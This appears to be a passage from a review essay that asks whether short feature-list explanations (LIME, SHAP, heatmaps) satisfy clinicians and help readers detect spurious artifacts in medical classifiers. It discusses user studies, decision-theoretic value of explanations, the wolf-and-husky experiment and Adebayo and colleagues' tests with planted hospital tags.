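To keep such prior knowledge out, psychologists often invent illnesses of an alien species. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an alien has two symptoms. Disease A causes both and affects one alien in 1,000. Disease B causes only the first symptom, disease C causes only the second, and each affects one alien in 20. If B and C occur independently, one alien in 400 has both, which makes the two-disease explanation 2.5 times as likely as disease A. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, work by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo, including a 2007 paper, indicates that people need disproportionately more evidence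 to accept a complex explanation than a simple one. They might therefore choose disease A even though it is less likely.

The same review classes this as a preference people have, not a feature that makes explanations objectively better. *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust* also advises caution in applying the alien experiments to real symptom checkers, because real patients do have prior knowledge and most of the experiments required high literacy.

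Another study, by Zemla and colleagues (2017), found that people preferred explanations of everyday phenomena that gave several causes, according to a summary in *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025). To explain a social trend, for example, people preferred a combination of policy, demographics and behavior to any single cause. They tended to feel that an event was not fully explained until they had heard all the salient causes, even if the added causes were not factual.

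These results can be reconciled. The illness experiments involve several symptoms that one disease can explain. A social trend is a single outcome with many contributing causes, so naming only one leaves something out. A classifier's prediction is similar, because many inputs contribute to one output, and a feature list names only some of them. The experiments on simplicity therefore support a doctor who explains a sneeze and a headache by saying "flu" much more than a program that explains the prediction "flu" by naming two symptoms out of twenty.

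Domnich and colleagues add that doctors preferred the explanations with the most causes, which would count against short lists. They cite *Exploring Commonalities in Explanation Frameworks* (2024), an earlier survey that shares two authors with their paper. Only two doctors completed its medical questionnaire, which concerned patients at high risk of diabetes, so the result is very weak evidence about doctors in general.

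### Selecting the causes to mention

People who want several causes still don't want all of them. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* divides explaining into finding the causes of an event, selecting a small subset to mention, and evaluating the result. It traces ideas about selection to John Stuart Mill, who thought choosing one cause over the others was essentially arbitrary, but that people tend to pick unexpected conditions and precipitating causes.

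LIME also selects features, but by the size of their weights, so its short list can be faithful to the model and still leave out what the reader needs. Suppose a model predicts that a patient is likely to die, and age has the largest weight. A doctor explaining the same judgment to a colleague would probably start with the drop in blood oxygen an hour ago, because the colleague already knows the patient's age and can't treat it. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) makes a similar point about emergency physicians, who look for immediate causes that they can change. It argues that what counts as a valid medical explanation depends on the clinical task.

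*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* also describes explanations as contrastive, meaning that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of some alternative. A doctor who expected bronchitis wants to know why the classifier predicted flu instead. If the classifier only distinguishes flu from no flu, its feature list may give a large weight to "cough", which fits bronchitis just as well. The list would then not explain why the prediction was flu rather than bronchitis.

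A satisfied reader may also overestimate how much she has learned. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil reported that people rated their understanding of everyday devices, such as zippers, lower after trying to write out how the devices worked. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. A doctor who says she understands a classifier might also lower her rating after trying to predict its next output, but most rating studies don't include this test.

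### What clinicians say they want

The most direct evidence on short lists comes from a preprint by Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*. They surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two academic medical centers about a neural network that predicts whether a hospital ward patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each participant saw three explanations, in random order, for each of five synthetic patients whom the network had flagged as high-risk.

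One explanation listed five to seven features with scores from Integrated Gradients. This method doesn't fit a local surrogate, but its display is also a short feature list. Another explanation was a counterfactual, which showed how the patient's measurements would have to differ for the risk to fall below the threshold. A third was a rule, a set of conditions that together were enough for the high-risk prediction (for instance, a heart rate above 92 and a respiratory rate above 20, along with certain lactate and oxygen values).

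Participants rated their agreement with several statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement). Brown and colleagues also asked them to rank the five features that best indicated the patient's risk, and let them revise the ranking after each explanation.

| Average result | Feature list | Counterfactual | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It increased my trust in the prediction" | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
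| "It increased my understanding of the model" | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| "I understood the explanation" | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Features re-ranked afterwards | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The statements are paraphrased. The feature list scored highest on every measure, though the ratings were lukewarm. An average of 0.54 is about halfway between "neutral" and "agree somewhat". The differences between explanation types were statistically significant when participants rated individual cases. When they rated each type overall at the end, the list still had the highest averages, but its lead in trust and understanding was no longer significant.

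Of the 39 participants, 30 preferred seeing the top few features to seeing all of them, and 32 of 38 preferred a short list of conditions to the full rule. This is good evidence that clinicians don't want to read everything. It doesn't show that they prefer five features to ten, because the alternative was every feature, and the network used 55 features at many points in time. Eighteen participants wanted to see several types of explanation together.

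The design also kept participants from seeing what a short list can omit. The table of patient data showed only 13 of the network's 55 features, the ones that appeared in at least one explanation. If the network had relied on any other feature, participants could not have noticed that the explanations left it out. An expert clinician had checked that the patients were realistic and looked high-risk, so the explanations always accompanied a believable prediction. This is a sensible way to compare formats, but it doesn't show how clinicians would rate a list that contained an artifact or omitted one.

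The changes in ranking are more informative than the ratings because they record what participants did. After seeing the list, participants moved an average of 0.81 features in their rankings, so the explanation affected their view of the patient as well as the model. Brown and colleagues regard this as a useful second opinion, but it would be useful only if the network had learned sound medicine. They also warn that explanations accompanying incorrect predictions have led to worse decisions in earlier work.

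Clinicians don't always give high ratings to the kind of explanation they write themselves. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), experts wrote their own explanations of diagnoses, and a list of symptoms was the third most frequent pattern. Yet they ranked the study's attribution-based arguments, which resemble such lists, lower than that frequency would suggest. This may be because the experts often combined several patterns in one explanation, whereas a feature list has only one. They also asked for information about the quality of the prediction and of the explanation, which feature weights alone don't provide.

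The setting also matters. *Visual explanations for polyp detection* (2022) asked doctors about explanations drawn on colonoscopy images. One said there is no time to check an explanation during the procedure. Another wanted explanations for research but not for clinical work. A third thought it reasonable to expect explainability but noted that people read assumptions into an explanation about the AI's process, which may be wrong.

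### Twelve cardiologists and a SHAP report

Some developers use ratings like these as evidence that their system is trustworthy. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that detects abnormal heartbeats from 40 features of an electrocardiogram. They used SHAP to score the features for each beat and a language model to turn the largest scores into a short written report.

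Twelve cardiologists reviewed the reports. Eleven agreed that the report increased their trust in the prediction, and eleven found the explanation of a normal beat plausible. Ten found the explanation of an abnormal beat clear, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. Only seven thought it offered new clinical insights.

These ratings are high, but without a comparison condition we can't tell how much of the approval was due to SHAP. The language model may have contributed a good deal. In one published example, SHAP assigned large scores to a wide QRS complex (the spike that marks the contraction of the heart's main chambers) and an inverted T-wave. The report added that these were strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction, a type of early heartbeat. SHAP scores don't include this kind of medical justification, so a cardiologist who rates the report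 as plausible is partly rating the language model's knowledge of cardiology.

Khalid and colleagues also conclude that the model has not learned spurious correlations, because its three most important features are the ones a cardiologist would look at first. Averaged over the test set, these were the duration of the QRS complex, the interval to the next beat and the height of the T-wave.

This doesn't follow. All 40 features were measurements the researchers had chosen to describe a heartbeat. If one recording device slightly changed the shape of the signal, and the sicker patients had worn that device, the artifact could only show up in the list as a difference in a measurement such as QRS duration or T-wave height. A test on new data is better evidence, and Khalid and colleagues ran one. The model's F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms) fell from 0.928 on the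 original dataset to 0.885 and 0.861 on two others. They attribute the drop to differences in patients, equipment and labeling, which is reasonable but doesn't rule out some reliance on artifacts.

### Satisfaction when the diagnosis changes

A patient may judge explanations differently from a doctor. In *Examining the effect of explanation on satisfaction and trust*, Alam and Mueller (2021) asked undergraduates to play patients who consult a fictional diagnostic system called MediBot over six simulated weeks. MediBot first diagnoses irritable bowel syndrome, the most likely condition. The patient doesn't recover, and after further tests MediBot correctly diagnoses celiac disease. Participants rated their satisfaction and trust each week.

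The first experiment had 80 participants in three groups. One group received no explanations. Another received a tutorial at the start, which warned that MediBot pursues the most likely diagnosis first and can therefore be wrong. The third received a weekly chart of the probability of each disease, with a text justifying the current decision. The weekly justifications raised satisfaction, mainly around the time the diagnosis changed. The tutorial did not affect satisfaction during the scenario, even though it had described exactly what would happen. However, participants who received it gave higher ratings at the end for how well they understood MediBot's method.

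The second experiment, with 113 new participants, compared kinds of justification. In this version, MediBot's first tentative diagnosis is giardia, a parasitic infection. One group read text rationales. Another read rationales with charts showing how strongly each symptom pointed to each disease, which Alam and Mueller compare to LIME's output. A third read rationales with examples of similar patients, and a control group received no explanation.

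During the weeks when the diagnosis was in doubt, the charts and the examples each led to higher satisfaction than no explanation. The text alone did not, although it contained all the justifications that accompanied the charts and examples. Before and after those weeks, satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups.

The charts are fairly close to short feature lists, so this is some evidence that such lists satisfy people, though MediBot's charts came from a simple probability model rather than LIME, and the participants were students imagining they were ill. But the course of the illness mattered more than the explanation. In the second experiment, the partial eta squared for satisfaction, which measures how much of the variation goes with a given factor, was 0.25 for time and 0.04 for the type of explanation. Everyone was satisfied once MediBot had found the right disease.

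Alam and Mueller recommend putting effort into explanations for cases where the system may be wrong, since patients might otherwise abandon it. Patience with MediBot was justified because its early diagnoses were the best available given the evidence, but it would not be justified with a classifier that relied on a hospital tag. If explanations keep people satisfied when a system visibly errs, they could also keep people from asking whether the error has a deeper cause. The experiments didn't test this, because MediBot never had a hidden fault.

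### Do satisfied readers understand the classifier?

A better test of ratings compares them with what readers can work out about a classifier. *GANterfactual* (2022) made this comparison with 118 participants and a neural network that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three explanation types. LIME highlighted the five most important patches of the image. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), another attribution method, produced a heatmap of individual pixels. The counterfactual condition showed an altered X-ray that the network would classify the other way, usually with cloudy areas of the lung added or removed.

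Participants saw twelve X-rays, half of which the network had misclassified, and tried to predict its output for each. They then described what they thought it relied on, rated the explanations on a standard satisfaction scale, and said how much they trusted the system.

Participants who saw the counterfactual images were more satisfied with them than others were with LIME's patches, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. They were also better at predicting the network's outputs, by an average of 1.55 standard deviations, and at describing what the network responded to, which was the cloudiness of the lungs. Participants who saw LIME or LRP often named locations in the body instead, such as the abdomen, spine or armpits.

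So satisfaction and understanding went together, at least in the comparison between counterfactuals and LIME. Participants who saw LIME's patches understood the system much less than those who saw counterfactuals, but they didn't trust it significantly less. The researchers remark that this trust might not be justified.

These results do not show that LIME lists are unsatisfying in general. The highlighted patches had no names, unlike items from a health record, and a clear lung occupies the same place in the image as a cloudy one. Most participants were laypeople, and only eight reported any experience in health care. The counterfactuals were also flawed, as about one in eight of those made from X-rays labelled as pneumonia failed to change the network's classification.

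Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of image classifiers. Their total of 861 clinicians includes more than a hundred people with no medical background, who came from the pneumonia study, the largest in the review. They also report that the counterfactuals in that study were trusted more than both other methods, but the original study found no significant difference in trust between counterfactuals and LIME.

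Thirty-seven of the 51 studies in the review used attribution methods, mostly heatmaps. Twenty-one collected clinicians' opinions or a few experts' visual checks without measuring change in diagnoses. Among studies that used a dedicated instrument, 25 of 33 found that explanations were understandable and 24 of 33 found that they increased trust. Six studies tested whether explanations protect clinicians from accepting wrong predictions, and only two found that they did. The reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias, largely because few clinicians took part.

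In one of the better studies in the review, 27 ophthalmologists answered questions about six types of output and often overestimated how well they had understood them. This is close to what the illusion of explanatory depth would predict. In another, 28 clinicians saw increasingly detailed explanations of a breast cancer classifier. More detail made the explanations harder to understand and had no effect on trust, which fits the preference for short lists in Brown and colleagues' survey.

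### What satisfaction ratings measure

Domnich and colleagues studied which qualities of an explanation are associated with satisfaction. They used 206 people's ratings of 30 counterfactual statements, and excluded ten raters who had failed several checks. In one statement, a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education works 20 hours a week and earns less than average, and she would need a bachelor's degree to earn more than average. Participants rated each statement on overall satisfaction and seven more specific qualities.

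The seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Feasibility (whether the suggested change is realistic) and trust (whether the change would have the promised effect) mattered most. With the other ratings held constant, one extra point on either was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction on a six-point scale, compared with 0.17 for completeness. The other five qualities alone accounted for 58% of the variation, and completeness was the most important of them.

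Participants rated complexity on a scale from "too simple" to "too complex". High satisfaction was most common near the middle, and low satisfaction was more frequent at both extremes. Overall, complexity ratings were largely independent of the other ratings. People apparently want an explanation to be about as long as the matter requires, rather than as short as possible, but they differ over how long that is. Rating patterns also varied with medical background and machine learning experience.

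The seven qualities do not include fidelity, which participants could not have judged because they never saw the model. The researchers had also rewritten some of the statements to get a wider range of quality, so people were sometimes rating sentences that no algorithm had produced. "A degree would raise her income" is satisfying if it is true of the labor market, whether or not it is true of the classifier.

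Ratings of feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness also tended to rise and fall together, mostly reflecting a single underlying factor. This suggests that people form a general impression of an explanation and express it on every scale, so it is risky to treat "I understand the model better" as a measure of understanding. In Brown and colleagues' survey, the feature list scored highest on trust, understanding and influence, which could be partly because respondents liked the format in general.

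Researchers can measure how much of a rating comes from the format by including a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but contains no information about the decision. Examples are a bar chart with random weights and the sentence "The system predicted pneumonia because the film matched its pattern for pneumonia". If readers rate the placebic explanation as highly as the real one, their ratings don't reflect content. Brown and colleagues didn't include one, and neither did Khalid and colleagues or the pneumonia study. Alam and Mueller compared explanations with no explanation, which shows that charts please people but not whether the charts had to be correct.

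Zemla and colleagues' participants liked additional causes even when the causes weren't factual, which suggests that an explanation can satisfy people without being accurate. MediBot's text rationales contained the relevant information but did no better than no rationale, so relevant information may not be enough to satisfy people. A more direct test would give some readers the list for the classifier they were examining and others an equally plausible list from a different classifier. Satisfaction could be a useful sign of quality only if the second group gave lower ratings.

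### Valuing an explanation by the decision it improves

Decision theory offers a measure that does not depend on ratings. It treats an explanation as information and asks how much better a person could choose after receiving it. Let $a$ be the action, $\theta$ the fact that she doesn't know, and $u(a,\theta)$ the payoff. If $I$ is what she knows already and $E$ is the explanation, its value is

$$V(E) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid I,E]\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\theta)\mid I]\Big].$$

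The first term is her average payoff when she picks the best action given everything she knows, including the explanation. The second is her average payoff when she picks the best action without the explanation.

For example, with invented numbers, a hospital must decide whether to adopt a pneumonia classifier that has a 20% chance of being faulty because it relies on a hospital tag. Adopting a sound classifier gains 10 points, adopting a faulty one loses 30, and rejecting either scores 0. Without an explanation, adopting gains 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 points on average, so the hospital adopts. An explanation that always revealed the fault would let the hospital avoid every faulty classifier and raise the average to 0.8 × 10 = 8 points, so the explanation is worth 6 points.

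Now suppose the hospital reads a set of feature lists. The tag appears in them for 60% of faulty classifiers and, by chance, for 5% of sound ones. The hospital should reject the classifier if the tag appears and adopt it otherwise, which yields 0.76 × 10 − 0.08 × 30 = 5.2 points on average. The lists are worth 5.2 − 2 = 3.2 points, or 1.6 if the readers recognize the tag as a problem only half the time.

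A tidy list of symptoms that looks the same for faulty and sound classifiers is worth zero, even if the doctors on the committee find it satisfying. $V(E)$ can't be negative, because an ideal reader can always ignore an explanation, but real readers may do worse with one than without it. If the chance of a fault were 30%, for example, adopting the classifier would lose 2 points on average, so the committee should reject it. A committee that adopted it because the list was convincing would lose those 2 points on average.

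The calculation also accounts for the time it takes to read a list. For an ideal reader, a longer list is never worth less than a shorter one that it contains, but for a doctor in the middle of a colonoscopy, the time spent reading reduces the list's value. It therefore makes sense that Brown and colleagues' participants preferred short lists, but the best length would depend on the decision. A hospital deciding once whether to buy a system has time to read more than a nurse answering an alert.

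*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) takes a related approach and judges explanations by success at a specific task. It replaces the ideal reader with an algorithm that receives the explanations and tries to do the task. On a task that required reasoning about how a model would respond to changed inputs, the algorithm reached up to 99.7% accuracy with LIME, better than with the other explanations tested. People recruited online averaged 69.4% on the same task with LIME. Some did very well, but others didn't manage to use the information. With SHAP or no explanation, people generally did no better than chance.

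The gap between 99.7% and 69.4% is the difference between what an explanation contains and what people get out of it, and a satisfaction rating measures neither. But both the simulation and the formula need someone to specify the task beforehand. The hospital in the example could calculate the value of its lists because it had already assigned a 20% probability to the tag. It would have no such estimate for an artifact nobody had warned it about.

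## The first experiments with readers

The claim that short lists reveal artifacts nobody has mentioned goes back to three experiments with people in the 2016 LIME paper. Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between two text classifiers, asked other workers to repair the worse one, and showed machine learning researchers a classifier that confused huskies with wolves. The first two experiments used lists of words, but the third used highlighted patches of photographs, which are closer to a heatmap.

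"Why Should I Trust You?" tested the lists on simulated readers before recruiting people. It labeled a random quarter of the words in a set of product reviews untrustworthy, and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if deleting those words changed it. The simulated reader saw a LIME list of up to ten words, and distrusted the prediction if removing the untrustworthy words on the list changed the surrogate's prediction. The reader's judgments were more accurate with LIME than with three other methods, for every classifier tested.

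Part of this advantage came from the rules of the simulation. Two of the rival methods give no weights, so their simulated readers distrusted a prediction whenever a single untrustworthy word appeared. A random list of ten words contains at least one about 94% of the time ($1 - 0.75^{10}$), so a reader of random lists would have rejected nearly every prediction. Unlike real readers, the simulated readers also knew in advance which words to distrust.

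### Choosing between two classifiers

The first group of workers compared the two classifiers of atheist and Christian texts described earlier. The original relied on words from newsgroup headers, such as "Posting". The other was a version the researchers had retrained after removing many misleading words. The original had higher held-out accuracy but did worse on new web pages.

Ribeiro and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and describe them as people with basic knowledge about religion and no expertise in machine learning. Each worker saw six documents. Two bar charts appeared beside each document, one per classifier, showing up to six influential words, with colors marking the class that each word favored. The worker then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

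The experiment had four versions, with 100 workers each. The words came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method, which deletes the words that most support the prediction until the prediction changes or the list is full. The researchers chose the documents either at random or by submodular pick, their method for covering many features with few cases. Workers were good at finding the better classifier in all four versions. Submodular pick helped a great deal, and LIME did better than the greedy method with both ways of choosing documents. The greedy lists also worked, so readers can evidently benefit from a list of influential words that doesn't come from a local surrogate.

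Every version of the experiment included the lists, so we don't know how many workers would have chosen correctly from the documents and predictions alone. Ribeiro and colleagues instead compare their workers with held-out accuracy. They also cite *You are the only possible oracle* (Groce, Kulesza and colleagues, 2014) and report that its participants did not notice the serious problems in the same newsgroup data even after looking at many mistakes. This is evidence that the problems are hard to see in raw data, but it comes from different people doing a different task.

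The side-by-side display also made the choice easier. A worker could choose correctly by noticing that one column of words had more to do with religion, without realizing that the other classifier had learned to recognize newsgroup headers. A hospital inspecting a single classifier has no cleaned version to compare it with.

### Removing words

In the second experiment, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Each saw ten documents, with ten words listed for each document, and marked words for the researchers to remove before retraining. Ten workers produced ten new classifiers. Five more workers then inspected each of these, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round gave 250. None of the workers knew about the web pages the researchers used to measure accuracy.

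Accuracy on the web pages rose, and it rose more when submodular pick chose the documents. Workers took 3.6 minutes each on average, so the three who worked in turn on each final classifier took just under 11 minutes in total. Repeating the rounds probably helped because a classifier retrained without "Posting" can rely on another header word instead, and that word may not appear in the list until then.

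With submodular pick, the workers on each path removed 200 words on average. Three workers who each saw ten lists of ten words saw at most 300 different words, so they deleted at least two-thirds of the words they saw. The classifier may have depended that heavily on irrelevant words, or workers may have marked anything that wasn't plainly religious, which is a good strategy for this task. Ribeiro and colleagues report that at least half of the users chose 174 of the 200 words and that all of them chose 68. They take this agreement as a sign that users were converging on similar correct models, but agreement would also be high if everyone followed the same crude rule.

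That rule would work badly on a health record. Suppose a list includes the hour when a nurse drew the patient's blood. Doctors order tests at 3 a.m. mostly for patients they are worried about, so the hour may indicate how sick someone is, but it also reflects one hospital's routines. Someone editing the list could discard useful predictors by deleting every item that no textbook mentions, or preserve artifacts by keeping every item with a plausible explanation.

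The request to mark words for removal also hinted to the workers that some words were bad, although nobody told them about headers. The experiment lacked a comparison group that marked words from another list, such as the words most correlated with one class in the training data, which can be computed without an explanation method. "Posting" might well have ranked near the top of such a list.

Still, the basic idea has held up in later work on text. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) surveys research in which people inspect explanations and give feedback that developers use to fix the model. In *FIND* (2020), people improved neural text classifiers by using word clouds to identify irrelevant hidden features and disabling them. These word clouds describe components of the model rather than individual predictions. *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*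 (2021) had practitioners look for planted artifacts in film reviews. When the explanation consisted of influential training reviews, and users had to infer why those reviews mattered, most gave up early. Naming the suspicious words apparently saves readers a lot of work, at least when they are already looking for an artifact.

### Wolves and huskies

The third experiment is the one people usually retell. A University of California, Irvine news item about a talk by Singh describes a student's classifier that seemed to work at first but turned out to be detecting snow. In the paper, Ribeiro and colleagues created the flaw deliberately by picking 20 training photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's color, position or pose.

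The 60 photographs matter because a highlighted patch doesn't by itself show that a classifier relies on a shortcut. *Feature salience* (2026) criticizes the common assumption that strongly highlighted features are informative for the task. Its example is a photographer's watermark that an attribution method highlighted in pictures of horses and cars. Researchers concluded that the method had exposed a shortcut, but only a separate look at the data established that the watermark was associated with one class. Ribeiro and colleagues already knew what their classifier did, so they could tell which participants were right about it.

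The participants were 27 graduate students and professors in machine learning and related fields, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions and no explanations. The classifier was right about eight, but it labelled a husky in snow "wolf" and a wolf without snow "husky". Participants said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the LIME explanations and answered again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each one mentioned snow or the background.

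| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Twelve people had named snow before seeing any explanation. They could infer it from the photographs because all ten predictions matched the presence or absence of snow, and the two mistakes helped show whether the classifier was using the snow or the animal. In an ordinary held-out set from the same source, every wolf would be in snow, so there would be no such mistakes to learn from and the explanations might have added more. The twelve had also speculated about other patterns, and participants were much more certain about snow after seeing the explanations.

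Of the 15 people who had not mentioned snow at first, at least 13 did so after seeing the explanations. If people had been equally likely to change their answers in either direction, a change this lopsided would occur fewer than three times in 1,000. The evidence for the drop in trust is weaker. Under the same assumption, a change like that would occur between 2 and 9 times in 100, depending on how many people switched in each direction, which the paper does not report. At least one person named snow and still trusted the classifier.

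Comparing people's answers before and after they saw the explanations can't separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of answering the same questions twice. People may notice more on a second look, and highlighting patches of snow when asking again suggests an answer. A comparison group could have answered twice with no explanations, or with uninformative ones.

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a version of the experiment, assigning each of 242 crowd workers to a single condition. They chose this design to avoid a flaw they saw in an earlier study of another kind, which always showed the same people the cases without explanations first. They used a similar biased classifier and six kinds of heatmap, but not LIME. In each of three rounds, a worker studied five photographs with the classifier's predictions and heatmaps, then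 tried to predict its output for seven new photographs without heatmaps. The classifier was wrong on half of the photographs, so being able to tell a wolf from a husky did not help workers predict its output.

In the last round, workers who had seen no heatmaps predicted 62.9% of the outputs correctly. Those who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, the best of the methods, predicted 84.1%. A third group saw dummy heatmaps, which marked visually striking regions without using the classifier, and scored 61.4%. So extra attention to the photographs doesn't explain the benefit. Across the rounds, three of the six methods were significantly better than no heatmap. These results are better evidence than the original experiment that highlighting can reveal a classifier's reliance on the background. Extending them to LIME's patches, which also mark regions, takes a smaller inference than extending them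 to a list of lab values.

The same six methods didn't help workers predict a network's outputs for a harder pair of animals, kit foxes and red foxes, half of which the network had misclassified. Colin and colleagues suspect this is because heatmaps show where to look but not what to look for, such as a particular ear shape. Snow is easier because it lies beside the animal and looks nothing like it. An artifact such as a scanner's contrast would probably be harder, like the foxes, because it changes how the lung itself looks.

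LIME may not reliably mark even the snow. For the bachelor's thesis *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, van Busschbach (2023) built a simpler version of the classifier that took pixels as inputs. LIME again marked white areas in the lower half of the two photographs labelled "wolf", but the results depended heavily on the sampling settings. This is weak evidence about the original experiment, since the rebuilt classifier got only seven of ten test photographs right and the thesis tested no readers.

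### How hard the artifacts were to find

All three experiments made the four conditions for detection easy to meet.

| | Choosing a classifier | Removing words | Wolves and huskies |
|---|---|---|---|
| A case shows the artifact | Likely, as header words were common | Very likely, with ten documents per worker | Certain, with snow in five of ten photographs |
| The parts can express it | Yes, as single words | Yes, as single words | Yes, as patches of snow |
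| It ranks among the top features | Often, for words like "Posting" | Often, and retraining brought up more | Yes, as snow decided the prediction |
| The reader recognizes it | Easy, with a cleaned version alongside | Easy, for words unrelated to religion | Easy, for people trained in machine learning |

"Posting" appears in 22% of the training posts, so there is a 77% chance that at least one of six random posts contains it. The chance was 11% for the hospital tag in the earlier example.

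Readers can miss an artifact even when the explanation is a list of words. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) applied LIME to a classifier that separates newsgroup posts about cryptography from posts about electronics. For one post, LIME listed "crypto", "sternlight" and "netcom". The paper describes these words as relevant in content and says they make the model seem very credible. But Sternlight was the surname of a frequent poster in the cryptography newsgroup, and Netcom was an internet provider. The classifier had apparently learned who was writing, the kind of artifact that Ribeiro and colleagues had warned about in the same collection of posts. The list contained evidence of this, but researchers studying LIME's reliability took it as a good sign. For a second post, the listed words were plainly uninformative, so a reader's opinion of the classifier would depend on which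 post they saw.

There is also good evidence that these explanations reveal artifacts. Most of the crowd workers and researchers drew the right conclusion, though nobody had told the crowd workers about headers or the researchers about snow. Choosing by held-out accuracy would have led to the worse text classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues also say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for this newsgroup task that would not generalize. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for practitioners published by O'Reilly, they describe inspecting a classifier with 92.4% test accuracy. They read the list for one arbitrary post and saw that the prediction was right for the wrong reasons. They then counted the word "posting" in the data and confirmed that it hardly ever appeared in Christian posts. An odd item on the list prompted a check of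 the data, which is how detection is supposed to work. But this is an anecdote about experts inspecting their own classifier, with no record of how many artifacts they overlooked.

The experiments mostly measured whether readers recognized an obvious artifact once it was in view. The wolf experiment gives a rough recognition rate of 87% (13 of 15). In the earlier example of a tag on 2% of films, raising the reader's recognition rate from 50% to 87% would raise the chance of discovering the tag in fifty random films from 22% to only 35%. None of the experiments compared readers who had been warned about artifacts with readers who had not, as *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) later did.

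## Controlled tests with unannounced artifacts

Julius Adebayo and three colleagues open *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* with an engineer who receives a trained classifier for knee arthritis, unaware that it relies on a hospital tag in the radiographs. To test whether explanations would help her, they built classifiers to rely on an artifact, compared their explanations with those of sound classifiers, and asked 200 people to judge both.

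### Planting an artifact and checking that the classifier uses it

Adebayo and colleagues trained classifiers to sort hand radiographs into five stages of bone age, grade knee radiographs from 0 to 4 for osteoarthritis, and identify ten dog breeds in photographs. For each task, they added an artifact to the training images of one class. The artifact was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the hand radiographs, they added it to the images of children who had not yet reached puberty.

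A classifier may ignore a planted artifact if the bones already tell it enough, so they checked each one with a spurious score. They took clean images that the classifier had assigned to some other class, added the artifact, and counted how often the prediction switched to the marked class $j$:

$$\text{spurious score} = P\big(f(x + \text{artifact}) = j \;\big|\; f(x) \neq j\big).$$

They called a classifier spurious ("faulty" from here on) if the score was above 0.85, and normal ("sound") if it was below 0.1 for every class and every artifact. If the tag were pasted onto a hundred films of older children, a faulty classifier would change its prediction to pre-puberty for more than 85 of them, and a sound one for fewer than ten.

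They then made heatmaps with the gradient, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, but not LIME. The gradient shows how much the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. SmoothGrad averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, and guided backpropagation keeps only the positive signals while it traces the output back to the pixels.

### What the heatmaps revealed

To compare two heatmaps, Adebayo and colleagues used the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for unrelated natural photographs. They regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. With this index they made the following comparisons:

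- **Artifact known.** They compared the faulty classifier's heatmap for a tagged image with an ideal heatmap that highlights only the tag. A high value means that someone who already suspects the tag can confirm the suspicion.
- **Clean images.** They compared the faulty and the sound classifier's heatmaps for the same untagged image. A high value means that the faulty classifier looks normal as long as no tag is in view.
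- **False alarm.** They compared the two classifiers' heatmaps for the same tagged image. A high value means that the sound classifier looks as if it relied on the tag. In a variant, they compared the sound classifier's heatmap with the ideal one.

| Images | Method | Artifact known | Clean images | False alarm | False alarm, against ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
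| Hands | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Hands | Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| Knees | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Knees | Integrated gradients | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
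| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Dogs | Integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

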